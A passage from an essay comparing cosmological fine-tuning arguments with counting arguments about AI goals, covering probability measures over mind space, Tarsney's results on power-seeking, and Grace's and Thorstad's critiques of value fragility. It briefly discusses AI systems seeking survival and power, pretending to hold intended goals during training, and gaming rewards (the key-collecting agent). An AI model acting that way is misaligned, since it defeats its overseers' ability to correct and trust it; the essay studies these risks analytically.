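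With an exponential distribution, the bound depends only on the ratio between the two ends of the life-permitting range. If the top of that range is twice the bottom, the bound is 25 percent in any units. The method therefore distinguishes fine from coarse tuning on an infinite range of possible values, which the uniform measure could not do.

But the third row shows how easily the results change. If gravity can repel as well as attract and the average is not fixed, a very narrow bell curve can fit entirely inside the life-permitting range, and the bound jumps from almost 0 to 1. The same thing happens if we describe a positive constant by its logarithm, which can be positive or negative. The same universes permit life, but the constant now counts as coarsely rather than finely tuned. Maximum entropy gives a distribution only after someone has chosen the variable and decided which facts about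 it to hold fixed.

### When physics supplies the measure

These repairs all rely on a distribution that somebody has to choose. It would be better if physics supplied the measure, and in one part of cosmology it does. Many cosmologists explain why the universe is so flat and uniform by invoking inflation, a hypothetical burst of rapid expansion in the very early universe. If inflation is itself very improbable, it explains these features poorly. Cosmologists measure its length in e-folds, each of which multiplies distances by about 2.7. The usual requirement is about sixty e-folds, which multiply distances by about 10²⁶.

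In 2002, Kofman, Linde and Mukhanov argued in *Inflationary Theory and Alternative Cosmology* that inflation is not very improbable. They considered a tiny universe that begins at the Planck density, filled with a field that can drive inflation. The field has potential energy, as well as energy from its changes in time and its variation across space. Inflation begins if the potential energy at least equals the other two combined. They expected all three to be of similar size at the start, so they put the probability at a half, a tenth or perhaps a hundredth, and saw no reason for it to be exponentially small. They added that universes without inflation would collapse within about 10⁻⁴³ seconds, so most universes that last would be inflationary. *Probability of Inflation in Loop Quantum Cosmology* (2011) summarises their position as a probability "close to one", which fits the second argument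 better than the first.

Gibbons and Turok (2008) reached the opposite conclusion in *The Measure Problem in Cosmology*. They used a measure that Gibbons, Stephen Hawking and John Stewart had derived from the equations of general relativity for simple model universes, which are the same everywhere and in every direction. This measure is a version of the Liouville measure, which physicists use to calculate probabilities for gases. A collection of universes keeps the same size in this measure as the universes evolve, so the result should not depend on which point in their evolution is used to calculate it.

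The measure has an infinite total because the universes can be arbitrarily large. Gibbons and Turok made it finite by counting universes as the same when they are too nearly flat for any observation to tell them apart, which in effect puts a cutoff on size. They found that the probability of *N* e-folds of inflation is roughly e^(−3*N*), or about 7 × 10⁻⁷⁹ for sixty e-folds.

Kofman and colleagues had not used this measure, and they had already rejected a similar argument by Stefan Hollands and Robert Wald, who held that inflation must be as improbable as its time reversal, in which a collapsing universe deflates. Kofman and colleagues replied that this assumes the universe's evolution preserves the measure, whereas inflation starts with no particles and ends with an enormous number. Hollands and Wald answered in *Comment on Inflation and Alternative Cosmology* that even the simple model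 their critics had used has a natural invariant measure, and that inflation and deflation are equally probable under that measure.

Even researchers who accept the measure disagree about the result. In 2010, Sean Carroll and Heywood Tam used the same measure as Gibbons and Turok and found that inflation was almost certain. Schiffrin and Wald (2012), in *Measure and Probability in Cosmology*, traced the discrepancy to the cutoff, an explanation they credit to earlier work by Hawking and Don Page.

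Their introductory example is the probability that a positive whole number is even. In the usual order 1, 2, 3, 4, …, half of the numbers up to any large point are even. In the order 1, 3, 2, 5, 7, 4, …, with two odd numbers before each even one, the proportion approaches a third. Both lists contain every positive whole number exactly once, but the answer depends on the order because there are infinitely many even numbers and infinitely many odd ones. The same is true of universes with and without inflation. It is not true of a finite life-permitting range on an endless line, where every cutoff gives the same limit of zero.

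A simplified calculation shows how this works for universes. Suppose that inflating and non-inflating universes are equally common at every starting size, that the measure grows with the cube of the size, and that inflation makes a universe ten times larger while the others stay the same size.

- With a cutoff at size 1,000 before inflation, both kinds contribute 1,000³, and the probability of inflation is 1/2.
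- With a cutoff at size 1,000 after inflation, an inflating universe counts only if it started at size 100 or less. The inflating universes contribute 100³ and the others 1,000³, so the probability is 1/1,001.

Raising the cutoff to a million changes neither answer, since both contributions grow by the same factor. With *N* e-folds instead of a tenfold expansion, the late cutoff reduces the share of inflating universes by a factor of about e^(3*N*), which gives Gibbons and Turok's figure. In the actual model, Schiffrin and Wald obtained a probability of 0.99996 for at least sixty e-folds with an early cutoff and about 10⁻⁸⁰ with a late one. The measure of any fixed collection of universes stays constant, as the theory requires, but the two cutoffs select different collections.

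Gibbons and Turok have a sensible reason for their late cutoff, since it seems wrong to count indistinguishable universes many times. An early cutoff also seems natural, because it means counting universes by their initial conditions. Schiffrin and Wald don't choose between the two cutoffs, and conclude that calculating a probability of inflation requires more information than the measure contains. *Comments on the Canonical Measure in Cosmology* (2012) adds a variant in which the probability depends on the cutoff but is not exponentially small.

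A more complete theory might supply the missing information. Loop quantum cosmology is a speculative theory in which an earlier universe contracts and bounces. The bounce provides a special moment to apply the measure. According to *Probability of Inflation in Loop Quantum Cosmology*, the probability of enough inflation to match satellite observations is then very close to 1. This result depends on the theory being right and on the bounce being the proper moment to assign probabilities.

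A more basic doubt is whether the measure can be used for probabilities at all. The Liouville measure works for a box of gas because collisions between molecules take the gas through many different states, and the gas spends more time in larger regions of the space of possibilities. Schiffrin and Wald point out that the universe has not had time to do this on its largest scales. The only other justification they see is to suppose that a "blindfolded creator" chose the initial conditions by throwing a dart at a board with areas given by the measure, and they call this hypothesis unsupported. *Measure, Topology and Probabilistic Reasoning in Cosmology* (2015) also finds no known physical justification for the measure in cosmology.

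Barnes gives an example similar to the loaded die, an urn that holds one yellow ball and 99 purple ones. The urn's contents alone don't fix the probability of drawing yellow. If there is an even chance that the person drawing can see the balls and picks a favourite colour, which is equally likely to be yellow or purple, the probability of yellow is about 25 percent, compared with 1 percent for a random draw.

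## Is there a probability measure over possible minds and goals?

Physical constants have a scale on which people can compare the lengths of two ranges of values, but minds don't. To say that friendly goals occupy a tiny part of mind space, people need a way to measure parts of that space. The usual way is to describe minds as strings of bits and count the strings. The result depends first on whether the strings have a maximum length.

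### Infinitely many minds

In *The Universe of Minds*, the computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy (2014) treats every mind as a computer program that would show intelligence if it ran in a suitable body or simulated environment. A program is a string of zeros and ones, which we can read as a whole number in binary. Every mind therefore corresponds to a whole number, although some whole numbers correspond to no mind.

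Yampolskiy proves that there are infinitely many minds by taking a mind whose favourite number is *N*, copying it, and changing the copy's favourite number to *N* + 1. He counts two minds as different if they differ in a single piece of knowledge, so the copy is a new mind, and we can repeat the step forever. In a second proof he makes new minds by adding a delay of one nanosecond after every step of a mind's computation, then two nanoseconds, and so on.

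Minds correspond to whole numbers, so a single endless list could include them all. As with the endless line of constants, no uniform probability measure exists on this countably infinite list, because equal probabilities would add up to either zero or infinity instead of one.

Someone could follow Pruss and require only finite additivity. Each goal could then have probability zero, in which case every finite set of goals would too. This brings back the coarse-tuning objection. The probability of a friendly goal would be zero whether exactly one of infinitely many goals were friendly or 2 to the power of a trillion of them were. MIRI's reasons for thinking the target is small, such as the length of a full description of human values, would no longer matter, just as the physics of carbon didn't matter when the range of possible constants was infinite.

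Many sets that have nothing to do with friendliness also get probability zero. Yampolskiy remarks that the roughly 100 billion human minds that have ever existed are a small subset of the whole landscape. But every finite collection is a small subset of an infinite list, including all the AIs that anyone could build from the matter in the Solar System. A measure that gives probability zero to every AI people could build can't help predict which one they will build.

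There may also be infinitely many friendly minds. Changing a friendly mind's favourite number presumably leaves it friendly, so by Yampolskiy's proof, if there is one friendly mind, there are infinitely many, and the same is true of hostile minds. The share of friendly minds then depends on the order in which minds are listed, much as the probability of inflation depended on the cutoff. It approaches 1/2 if friendly and hostile minds alternate, and 1/1,000 if one friendly mind follows every 999 hostile ones. Yampolskiy suggests listing minds by their numerical value, which gives a definite order, but the same minds would have different numbers in a different programming language.

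### A cap on description length

Yampolskiy notes that a mind needs something to run on, so the physical limits of computation may set a maximum size. Yudkowsky's estimate of the number of minds also relied on a cap. Any cap makes the number of possible minds finite, so the normalizability problem disappears. But the choice of cap largely determines what a typical mind is like.

If strings can have at most three bits, there are 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 of them, and eight have exactly three bits. In general, there are 2ⁿ strings of exactly *n* bits and 2ⁿ⁺¹ − 2 strings of between one and *n* bits, so more than half of the strings have the maximum length. More than 99.9 percent are within nine bits of the maximum length.

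Suppose for now that every string is a different mind. Minds of a billion bits or less make up the whole space under Arbital's billion-bit cap, but only about one part in 2 to the power of 999 billion under Yudkowsky's trillion-bit cap. If all the friendly minds were among them, each bit added to the cap would roughly halve the friendly share, but if friendly minds were equally common at every length, raising the cap would not change it. The effect of raising the cap therefore depends on how friendliness varies with length, which we can't work out from the number of strings.

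The typical mind under this count would also be full of arbitrary detail. Yampolskiy proposes to measure a mind's complexity by the length of the shortest program that produces its string, known as its Kolmogorov complexity. A large number such as 10¹³ has a very short description, while 10,000 random digits usually have no description much shorter than themselves. There are few short strings to serve as descriptions, so fewer than one in 500 strings of *n* bits can have a description at least ten bits shorter than the string itself. Nearly every mind on the list would therefore have almost no pattern that would let a shorter program produce it, and engineers have no obvious reason to build minds like that.

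### How the machine reads the strings

The picture changes if different strings can produce the same mind. Suppose a machine reads a string from left to right until it has a complete program, runs the program, and ignores the rest of the string. A program of *k* bits fixes the first *k* bits and leaves the other *n* − *k* free, so 2ⁿ⁻ᵏ of the 2ⁿ strings run the same program. Its share of the strings is

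2ⁿ⁻ᵏ / 2ⁿ = 2⁻ᵏ

A 20-bit program accounts for about one string in a million, whether the strings are a hundred bits long or a trillion. *Does the Solomonoff Prior Double-Count Simplicity?*, an online post, gives the example of a one-kilobit program. By adding code that never runs, a programmer can turn it into nearly 2¹⁰⁰⁰ different two-kilobit programs with the same output.

Giving every string equal weight now strongly favours short programs. A 1,000-bit program gets 1,024 times as much weight as a 1,010-bit one. When every string was a different mind, the same equal weighting made long and complicated minds typical. The results differ only because the machine reads the strings differently.

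A small example shows how this could change the share of friendly goals. If each of the eight three-bit strings stands for a different goal and only 000 is friendly, the friendly share is 1/8. If the machine instead stops reading whenever the first bit is 0, and the one-bit program 0 has the friendly goal, the share is 1/2, because four of the eight strings begin with 0. If that program had a hostile goal and only 111 were friendly, the share would again be 1/8.

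This way of reading strings also removes the need for a cap. If a fair coin decides each bit until the machine has a complete program, a program of *k* bits has probability 2⁻ᵏ. These probabilities can't add up to more than 1, because no complete program is the beginning of another, so no sequence of tosses can produce two of them. The Solomonoff prior, named after the mathematician Ray Solomonoff, gives each output the total probability of all the programs that produce it.

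Choosing each bit of a program by a fair coin flip treats 0 and 1 equally, but it doesn't treat programs equally, let alone minds. The probabilities have a finite sum only because long programs get very little probability, just as a finite total for the constants required favouring some intervals over others. A preference for short programs may be easier to justify than a preference for certain intervals, but it still needs a separate argument, which the size of mind space doesn't provide.

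The length of a program also depends on the programming language. If a language had a single command for "make humanity flourish", a program with that goal could be very short. A programmer can run programs from one language in another by putting a translator in front of them. If the translator takes 1,000 bits, a program's share can differ between the two languages by a factor of up to about 2¹⁰⁰⁰, a 302-digit number.

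Belrose and Pope (2024), in *Counting arguments provide no evidence for AI doom*, raise a similar difficulty for the argument that AIs will have simple goals. A short description is a sign that a goal is likely if the language gives short descriptions to likely goals. But in such a language "simple" just means "likely", and we can't use our intuitions about which goals are simple to judge which goals are likely.

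A defender of the mind-space argument can fairly answer that a language with a command for human flourishing is rigged, since ordinary programming languages have no such command. Some defenders also hold that almost every reasonable measure gives friendly goals a small share. That reply raises the question of how to weigh the measures themselves.

A measure that favours short programs need not favour simple goals either. In a comment on Belrose and Pope's essay, the AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes imagines a specification that breaks off after the words "The goal is", so that the AI takes its goal from whatever bits come next in its memory. This specification is shorter than one that names helpfulness as the goal, but it gives the AI an arbitrary goal. Byrnes therefore regards counting arguments and simplicity arguments as two forms of the same argument. A simple specification leaves many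 bits free, and each way of filling them adds to the count.

Byrnes's example depends on what the machine does with the free bits. If it ignores them, all the strings that begin with a given short program produce one mind with one goal. If it reads a goal from them, the same strings produce a vast number of minds with different goals. To use the example as a forecast, someone would have to argue that a real AI, like the second machine, has a separate place for its goal, and that training leaves the goal stored there to chance.

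### Bertrand's paradox and the choice of what to count

Even if everyone agreed on a programming language, there would still be the question of whether to count programs at all. Bertrand's paradox shows why this matters. Draw an equilateral triangle inside a circle, with its corners on the circle, and then draw a random chord, a straight line joining two points of the circle. How likely is the chord to be longer than a side of the triangle? The answer depends on how one picks the chord:

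- Pick two points on the circle at random and join them. Turn the triangle so that one of its corners is at the first point. The chord is longer than a side if the second point falls on the arc between the other two corners, which is a third of the circle. The probability is 1/3.
- Pick a radius, then a random point on it, and draw the chord that crosses the radius there at a right angle. The chord is longer than a side if the point is less than halfway out from the centre. The probability is 1/2.
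- Pick a random point inside the circle and draw the chord that has this point as its midpoint. The chord is longer than a side if the point lies within an inner circle of half the radius, which has a quarter of the area. The probability is 1/4.

One method spreads the probability evenly over the chord's endpoints, another over its distance from the centre, and the third over its midpoint. Calling a chord "random" doesn't specify which method to use. The question has an answer once someone describes how they draw their chords, and a few hundred chords would be enough to check it.

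A question about the goals of a random AI is incomplete in the same way. Counting goals groups together all the minds that share a goal, and these groups may differ greatly in size. Suppose there are 1,000 possible designs and five possible goals, one of them friendly. If we count goals, the friendly share is 20 percent. If we count designs, it is 60 percent when 600 designs have the friendly goal and 0.1 percent when only one does.

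We could also count the ways an AI might behave, or the possible settings of a neural network. Neural networks are the type of program behind most current AI, and their behaviour depends on a very large number of adjustable values called weights. A measure that is uniform over one of these is generally not uniform over the others, because many settings of the weights can produce the same behaviour and many designs can share a goal. The fact that goals are convenient to talk about is no reason to think that AIs are spread evenly over them.

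Belrose and Pope object to counting arguments about AI because these arguments rest on the principle of indifference, which gives contradictory answers depending on how people divide up the possibilities. They conclude that even if most possible networks have some property, we can't infer that training is likely to produce a network with it.

The objection is strong against anyone who forecasts an AI's goals just by counting the possible ones. But it leaves the probability of friendly goals undefined, as the normalizability problem did for the constants, so it doesn't show that friendly goals are likely. A critic who expects AIs to be friendly needs evidence about how AIs get their goals, as much as a pessimist does.

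### Claims that hold for a whole class of measures

A defender doesn't have to pick one measure. On all three methods in Bertrand's paradox, a long chord is neither very unlikely nor almost certain, so we can say that much without knowing which of the three was used. Similarly, if a claim about goals holds on every measure in some large class, it does not matter which of them is right.

The philosopher Christian Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, takes this approach. He starts from a finite list of at least three possible outcomes. An agent's utility function gives each outcome a score from 0 to 1, and the agent chooses whatever has the highest expected utility, which is the average of the scores weighted by their probabilities. Tarsney calls a utility function randomly generated if it comes from a probability distribution that meets three conditions:

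- **Symmetry.** Swapping scores between outcomes never makes an assignment of scores more or less likely. A score of 0.9 for world peace and 0.2 for a world of paperclips is exactly as likely as the reverse, if the other scores stay the same.
- **Regularity.** The distribution rules out no range of utility functions in advance. If we picture each utility function as a point in a cube with one dimension per outcome, every region of the cube that has any volume gets a probability above zero.
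- **Non-uniformity.** The probability that the agent scores all outcomes equally is zero, since such an agent would have no goals to pursue.

Many different distributions meet these conditions. Tarsney does not assume that the scores are spread evenly between 0 and 1, or that one outcome's score is independent of another's.

Suppose there are *n* outcomes, *k* of them good for humanity, and a probability distribution over goals that treats all outcomes symmetrically and gives ties probability zero. Exactly one outcome then has the highest score, and by symmetry each is equally likely to be that one. The probability that a good outcome ranks first is therefore *k*/*n*. With ten outcomes, three of them good, it is 30 percent for every symmetric distribution without ties.

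This removes one difficulty with the constants, where the answer changed with the choice of variable. Squaring every score keeps the outcomes in the same order, so the figure stays at 30 percent.

The other difficulty remains, because someone still has to write the list of outcomes. Suppose we split each of the seven bad outcomes into a hundred versions, for instance by the colour of the paperclips. Now only three of the 703 outcomes are good, and the probability of a good outcome falls to about 0.4 percent. If we split the three good outcomes instead, 300 of the 307 outcomes are good, and the probability rises to about 98 percent. The possible futures and the rule of symmetry are the same in all three cases. We could make the probability as small as we liked by splitting the bad outcomes finely enough.

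We could try to avoid this by requiring an agent to give all versions of an outcome the same score, since an agent that likes paperclips probably doesn't love red ones and hate blue ones. The probability would then return to 30 percent however finely we split the outcomes. But the outcomes on the longer list would no longer be treated symmetrically, because red and blue paperclips must have equal scores while red paperclips and world peace need not. We would also have to judge which futures are versions of the same outcome. A human would see an enormous difference between a world of free people and one of people held in comfortable captivity, but an AI might give them the same score.

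Ranking a good outcome first is also a weaker property than having friendly goals. An agent might prefer a flourishing humanity to everything else but give almost the same score to a world without people. If that world were much easier to bring about, the agent might choose it.

### What the class of measures establishes about power

Tarsney's results concern instrumental goals, which are things an agent wants as a means to something else. He isn't trying to estimate how many goals are friendly. Other researchers had argued that power is useful for almost any final goal, and that AIs with very different final goals would therefore tend to seek it. Tarsney asks how much of this he can prove about an agent whose utility function is randomly generated.

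Tarsney defines power by the range of results an agent can bring about. Suppose one option leads to outcome X for certain, while another lets the agent choose between X and Y later. Assume again that ties have probability zero. By symmetry, the agent prefers Y with probability 1/2, in which case it takes the second option. If it prefers X, the two options are equally good, and Tarsney assumes it picks at random. The agent therefore keeps its choice open with probability 1/2 + 1/4, or 75 percent. If the second option offers ten outcomes including X, the probability is 95 percent.

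Tarsney proves a general version for options that involve chance. Each strategy open to an agent gives a lottery, a set of probabilities for the outcomes. If one option makes available all the lotteries of another plus others, a random agent is more likely to choose the first. If the larger set extends beyond the smaller one in every direction, the agent chooses it with probability 1, because it can always improve on the best lottery in the smaller set by moving a little probability from a worse outcome to a better one. Both results hold for every distribution that meets his three conditions.

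Survival is one of Tarsney's examples. An agent that no longer exists cannot affect anything, so only one lottery is left, and a surviving agent could usually get the same lottery by doing nothing. Free information is another example, because an agent can always ignore what it learns and act as it would have without it. Tarsney also extends the first result to options that lead to different outcomes. A random agent is still more likely to choose the larger set of lotteries if the smaller set fits strictly inside it once the outcomes are relabeled.

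Splitting outcomes is less of a problem here than it was for *k*/*n*. As long as one option offers everything the other does and more, a random agent is still more likely to choose it, however long the list of outcomes. But a finer list makes such cases rarer. For example, if the outcomes include whether the agent survived, a surviving agent cannot get exactly the outcome that its destruction would have brought. Tarsney accepts that real options seldom satisfy his conditions exactly, because most choices close off some possibilities and open others. He regards the results as useful idealisations.

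He also proves that the class of distributions does not settle every question about power. One of his examples, worked here with ten outcomes, gives an agent two options. The first lets the agent rule out one outcome, after which the other nine are equally likely. The second lets it raise the probability of one outcome to 3/12, leaving each of the others at 1/12. The table shows the highest expected utility that two kinds of agent can get.

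| Agent | Rule out one outcome | Raise one outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Easy to please: nine outcomes score 1 and one scores 0 | 1.00 | 0.92 |
| Hard to please: one outcome scores 1 and nine score 0 | 0.11 | 0.25 |

An agent that is easy to please wants protection against the one bad outcome, while an agent that is hard to please wants a better chance of the one good outcome. Some symmetric distributions produce almost only easy-to-please agents and others almost only hard-to-please ones, and both can satisfy regularity by leaving a tiny probability for everything else. The three conditions therefore don't determine which option a random agent is more likely to choose. Tarsney uses this example to prove that no complete ranking of options by power can predict random agents' choices on every distribution in his class.

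The results are most informative about an AI with a good chance of gaining nearly absolute power, which Tarsney defines as the ability to bring about almost any outcome with near certainty. Hardly any agent could do better by its own standards than by having such power, so most would want it unless getting it meant giving up a lot or they already expected a very good outcome. In a world with many competing powers, like today's, he thinks the results may be fairly uninformative.

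None of this gives a probability of friendly goals. An AI that wanted only to cure diseases would also benefit from surviving and acquiring resources, so a tendency to seek power doesn't distinguish friendly AIs from unfriendly ones. The tendency does make unfriendly goals more dangerous in a capable AI. Tarsney explicitly says he has not argued that the final goals of real AIs will be random or close to it.

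His symmetry condition is a form of the principle of indifference, applied to outcomes instead of whole utility functions. It is a reasonable way to represent complete ignorance about an agent's goals. But if it described how real AIs get their goals, an AI would be exactly as likely to prefer human extinction to human survival as the reverse. Developers train AIs to make the preference for survival more likely.

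## Can the argument be limited to goals close to human values?

If nobody can measure the whole of mind space, a defender of the mind-space argument might consider only the goals close to human values. Defenders of fine-tuning similarly argued that we need to know only what happens near the actual values of the constants.

### The fly on the wall

Leslie imagines a single bullet hitting a fly on a large, otherwise empty patch of wall. Leslie thinks this calls for an explanation, such as a marksman who aimed at the fly, even if other parts of the wall are covered in flies. By the same reasoning, physicists need to show only that life-permitting universes are rare among those with constants close to the actual ones, so they don't need a measure over all possible constants.

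The patch has a finite area, which avoids the normalizability problem. But as McGrew and colleagues pointed out about Leslie's bull's-eye, nobody has experience of how universes are distributed. Their coarse-tuning objection also returns, because someone has to choose the patch's size, and any finite life-permitting range is a tiny fraction of a large enough patch if the rest is lifeless.

In Reasonable Faith's *a fatal objection to the fine tuning argument*, a defender of fine-tuning finds it odd that the argument should get stronger as the comparison range grows, then lose all its force when the range becomes infinite. But the argument gets stronger only if the added universes are lifeless. Leslie's fly analogy allows for crowds of flies elsewhere on the wall, and including those areas makes a random shot more likely to hit a fly.

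A different objection, from Internet Infidels, a site critical of religion, is that local comparisons, including Collins's restricted range, ignore too much relevant information. Suppose the wall measures 1,000 square metres, the patch takes up 10 of them, and each fly covers one square centimetre. Flies cover half of the remaining wall, so there are about 5 million of them. If we know that the gun was pointing at the patch, a random shot had a 1 in 100,000 chance of hitting the lone fly, so the hit is strong evidence of a marksman.

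If the gun could have been pointing anywhere, a random shot had a 1 in 10 million chance of hitting this particular fly. A marksman who was happy to shoot any fly had only a 1 in 5 million chance of picking it. The hit is therefore about twice as likely with such a marksman as with a random shot, and the same would be true of a hit on any other fly. It is strong evidence only for a marksman who likes solitary flies. A speaker in the dialogue *Flies and Fine-tuning* (2015) makes this point about a designer, saying she can see why God might want a world with life, but not why God would want one surrounded by lifeless alternatives.

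### Fragile values

Yudkowsky gave a local argument about AI in his 2009 essay *Value is Fragile*. He argued that an AI could create a nearly worthless future if its goals lacked just one component of human values. One of his examples was boredom, which is missing from MIRI's aliens who keep replaying their best experience.

An argument limited to goals close to human values is a closer analogue of fine-tuning than one based on the size of mind space. Physicists start with the actual constants, change one, and work out whether life could still exist. Yudkowsky likewise starts with actual human values, removes one, and considers whether the future would still be worth having. Neither method requires counting all the alternatives.

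Looking at nearby alternatives is also easier to justify for AI than for fine-tuning. Nobody knows of anything that would have kept the physical constants close to their actual values, but developers try to give AIs goals that people would approve of, so we know roughly what training is aimed at. If training reliably produces goals close to human ones, the rest of mind space is irrelevant, and the pessimist has to show that near misses are both likely and disastrous. But the fragility of human values is a minor problem by comparison if training can produce goals far from human ones.

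### What counts as close

A claim about small changes needs a way to measure them. In *The Degree of Fine-Tuning in our Universe*, the astrophysicist Fred Adams (2019) reports that physicists have no agreed standard for how narrow a range must be to count as fine-tuned. They can measure the range in absolute terms, as a proportion of the constant's actual value, or as the factor by which the constant can change.

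Adams measures the range of acceptable values in decades, or factors of ten. If the largest value is a thousand times the smallest, the range is three decades wide. He counts a universe as viable if it has the stable nuclei, stars, planets and galaxies that life seems to need. For comparison, he calculates how precisely a listener must tune a radio.

| Quantity | Acceptable range in decades |
|---|---|
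| Strength of gravity | More than 10 |
| Energy scale of empty space | More than 10 |
| Fine-structure constant (electromagnetism) | 4 |
| Strength of the strong nuclear force | 3 |
| Mass of the down quark | 0.85 |
| AM radio station | 0.0043 |
| FM radio station | 0.00087 |

Adams concludes that tuning a radio takes far more precision than tuning a universe. But the energy scale of empty space must stay at least 20 orders of magnitude below the Planck mass. If every value up to the Planck mass were equally likely, the probability of an acceptable value would be at most 10⁻²⁰. The same acceptable range is enormous on a logarithmic scale, and Adams stresses that nobody knows the probability distributions from which the constants came.

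Distances between goals are even harder to define. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (Grace, 2022), the AI researcher Katja Grace objects on these grounds to Yudkowsky's example, which reduces a component of human values to zero and so tells us little about smaller errors. Suppose the worth of a future is the product of ten components, each rated from 0 to 1. If nine are at 1 and the tenth falls to 0, the future is worth nothing, but if the tenth falls to 0.9, the future keeps nine-tenths of its worth.

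Grace also argues that the target is a range of values, not a single point. People might still disagree about values after thinking as long as they liked, and even one person might reach different conclusions depending on how the thinking went. An AI whose values fell within this range would be no worse, on average, than other people deciding the future. She accepts that nobody knows how close to human values an AI's values need to be, and that some kinds of error might be catastrophic even if tiny.

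### Changing several things at once

Physicists can calculate what a changed constant would do, and some of their early conclusions were too pessimistic. According to Adams, the strong force could vary by only about 2 percent if stars had to make carbon by the usual route. But if the force were slightly stronger, the beryllium formed from two helium nuclei could be stable, and a third could join it at any time to make carbon. Physicists had also assumed that stars need stable deuterium, a heavy form of hydrogen, but Adams describes several ways stars could produce energy or heavy elements without it.

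Ranges can also widen when several constants vary together. With everything else fixed, the energy density of empty space could be only modestly larger than it is. If the early universe's density variations and proportion of ordinary matter could also be larger, the upper limit would rise by a factor of about 10²¹.

Harnik, Kribs and Perez (2006), in *A Universe Without Weak Interactions*, modelled a universe with no weak force, which in ours drives some radioactive decays and the first step of the Sun's hydrogen fusion. To compensate for its absence, they reduced the number of protons and neutrons relative to particles of light about a hundredfold. Much more deuterium then survives from the Big Bang, and stars can fuse it with ordinary hydrogen. By their calculations, these stars would burn for billions of years and make elements up to iron. They found no similar adjustments that would let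 the energy of empty space come anywhere near the Planck scale.

Wider ranges do not necessarily make life more probable. Suppose two constants can each take any value between 0 and 100, all combinations are equally likely, and life requires the constants to be within 1 of each other. If the second is fixed at 50, the first must lie between 49 and 51, which is 2 percent of its range. If both can vary, the first can take any value, but still only about 2 percent of the combinations permit life. Harnik and colleagues make no claim about how probable their combination of constants is.

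Yudkowsky's example also changes one thing while holding the others fixed. An AI that didn't mind repetition might still fill the future with variety if it were curious enough. Nobody can calculate the effects of such changes the way physicists calculate nuclear reactions, so the claim that values are fragile rests on intuitions about imagined futures. The physics gives some reason to distrust judgements of this kind, but it doesn't show that errors in an AI's goals would compensate for one another, because Harnik and colleagues chose their adjustments to make the universe work.

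### Learned faces

Even if only a tiny region of goals is acceptable, a learning system might acquire a goal within it. Grace compares human values with human faces. Faces are fragile in Yudkowsky's sense, since a face without a nose no longer looks normal, but image generators trained on photographs hardly ever leave out the nose. Almost no possible arrangement of pixels shows a face, yet these programs produce one nearly every time.

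Grace says a child drawing a face from memory might forget the nose, and a person writing down human values from memory might forget boredom. She suspects writing values down seemed closer to the plan in 2009, before neural networks became so good at learning from examples. She thinks an AI might carry out her values better than she does if it learned them as well as image generators have learned faces.

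Her critics reply that learning what people value is different from valuing it. A capable AI will understand human values, as it will understand chemistry, but it may use that understanding for other purposes. Grace acknowledges a version of this danger, in which an AI pretends to have the intended goals during training and its real goals could be almost anything.

The critics also object that an image generator produces typical faces, whereas an AI pursuing a goal looks for whatever scores highest. If we searched for the image that a face-recognition program rated most face-like, we would probably get something bizarre. Grace's defenders answer that generators don't work by such a search, and that a generator's most probable face looks perfectly normal. This is true, but it doesn't fully answer the objection, because someone who wants an excellent essay has little use for the most probable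 one. An AI that searches widely for good outcomes needs a standard of goodness that is accurate for unusual outcomes as well as typical ones.

A small calculation shows how the search can go wrong. Suppose a society divides its resources between freedom and comfort, with shares *x* and *y* that add up to 1. People want both, so the result is worth √(*xy*) to them. An AI has instead learned to score the result as 0.51*x* + 0.49*y*.

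| Freedom : comfort | Worth to people | AI's score |
|---|---|---|
| 40 : 60 | 0.490 | 0.498 |
| 50 : 50 | 0.500 | 0.500 |
| 60 : 40 | 0.490 | 0.502 |
| 100 : 0 | 0 | 0.510 |

Between 40:60 and 60:40, the AI's score is off by at most 3 percent. An AI that only imitated typical human choices would do little harm. But an AI that looked for the highest score would put everything into freedom, and people find freedom worthless without any comfort. More examples of ordinary societies might not reveal the error, because it becomes serious only at the extremes.

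The danger therefore depends on how hard the AI optimises. Grace doubts that developers will want relentless optimisers. If such systems often do damage, she expects customers to prefer ones that achieve much of what they ask without looking for strange new ways to do it. But some of the damage would fall on other people, she adds, so the market might still favour systems more relentless than is good for society.

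### Whether slight misalignment is catastrophic

In *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (June 2026), the philosopher David Thorstad argues that people who fear a catastrophe need to show much more than that an AI's goals are imperfect. An AI that placed slightly too much value on people drinking green tea would be misaligned, but that alone is no reason to expect it to disempower humanity. Thorstad describes two errors that would be serious enough. In "catastrophic underweighting", an AI sees much less harm in some kinds of human disempowerment than it should. In "rapid swamping", an AI values something else so highly that an achievable amount of that thing would outweigh the harm.

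Even the value of green tea could rapidly swamp an AI's other values, depending on how it adds up. Suppose an AI values human freedom at a trillion units and each cup of tea at one unit. If it could make eight billion people drink ten extra cups a day by taking away their freedom, the tea would outweigh the freedom in less than two weeks. But if the total value of tea could never exceed a billion units, no amount of tea would outweigh the freedom. The value of a single cup may be the same in both cases, so we can't tell whether the AI is safe just from knowing that this value is small.

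Thorstad finds the usual evidence for such large errors weak. In one well-known example, an AI told to cure cancer as fast as possible gives everyone tumours so that it can test treatments. When Thorstad put the idea to the language model GPT-4o, it refused and gave sensible moral reasons. This is evidence that a language model can recognise limits its instructions leave out, but its answer is weak evidence about what it would do with real power. Thorstad also discusses an AI trained to open chests with keys, which began collecting keys and ignoring the chests. He points out that such cases often involve very simple systems, and that the errors are much smaller than the kind that would lead an AI to disempower humanity.

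Thorstad also rejects attempts to infer danger from the number of ways an agent's values could be rearranged. Suppose he values helping an old lady across the street at 1, robbing her at −100, blackmailing her at −150 and murdering her at −500. There are 24 ways to assign these four scores to the four actions, and a crime gets the highest score in 18 of them. With 99 possible crimes, a crime would get the highest score in 99 percent of the rearrangements. But Thorstad doesn't think he was ever likely to grow up preferring a crime, because a person with a normal capacity for moral learning and a reasonable upbringing is unlikely to acquire such values. Adding more crimes to the list hardly changes that. In a forecast about AI, the goals that count as close are those that training could easily have produced instead.

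## Why does the tornado argument fail against evolution?

People who make the tornado argument also overlook what a process can easily produce. They get their enormous odds by treating evolution as a random draw.

### Hoyle and Wickramasinghe's calculation

Hoyle worked out the odds with his former student Chandra Wickramasinghe, who presented them in a statement for a 1981 court case in Arkansas over the teaching of creationism. An enzyme is a chain of amino acids, of which living things use 20 main kinds. Hoyle (1981), in *The Universe*, gives a typical enzyme about 200 links, which allows 20²⁰⁰, or about 10²⁶⁰, different chains. But Wickramasinghe (1981), in *Evidence in the Trial at Arkansas, 12/81*, did not require one exact chain. He assumed that only 15 sites in each enzyme need a particular amino acid and that the other sites can vary. The calculation then takes two steps:

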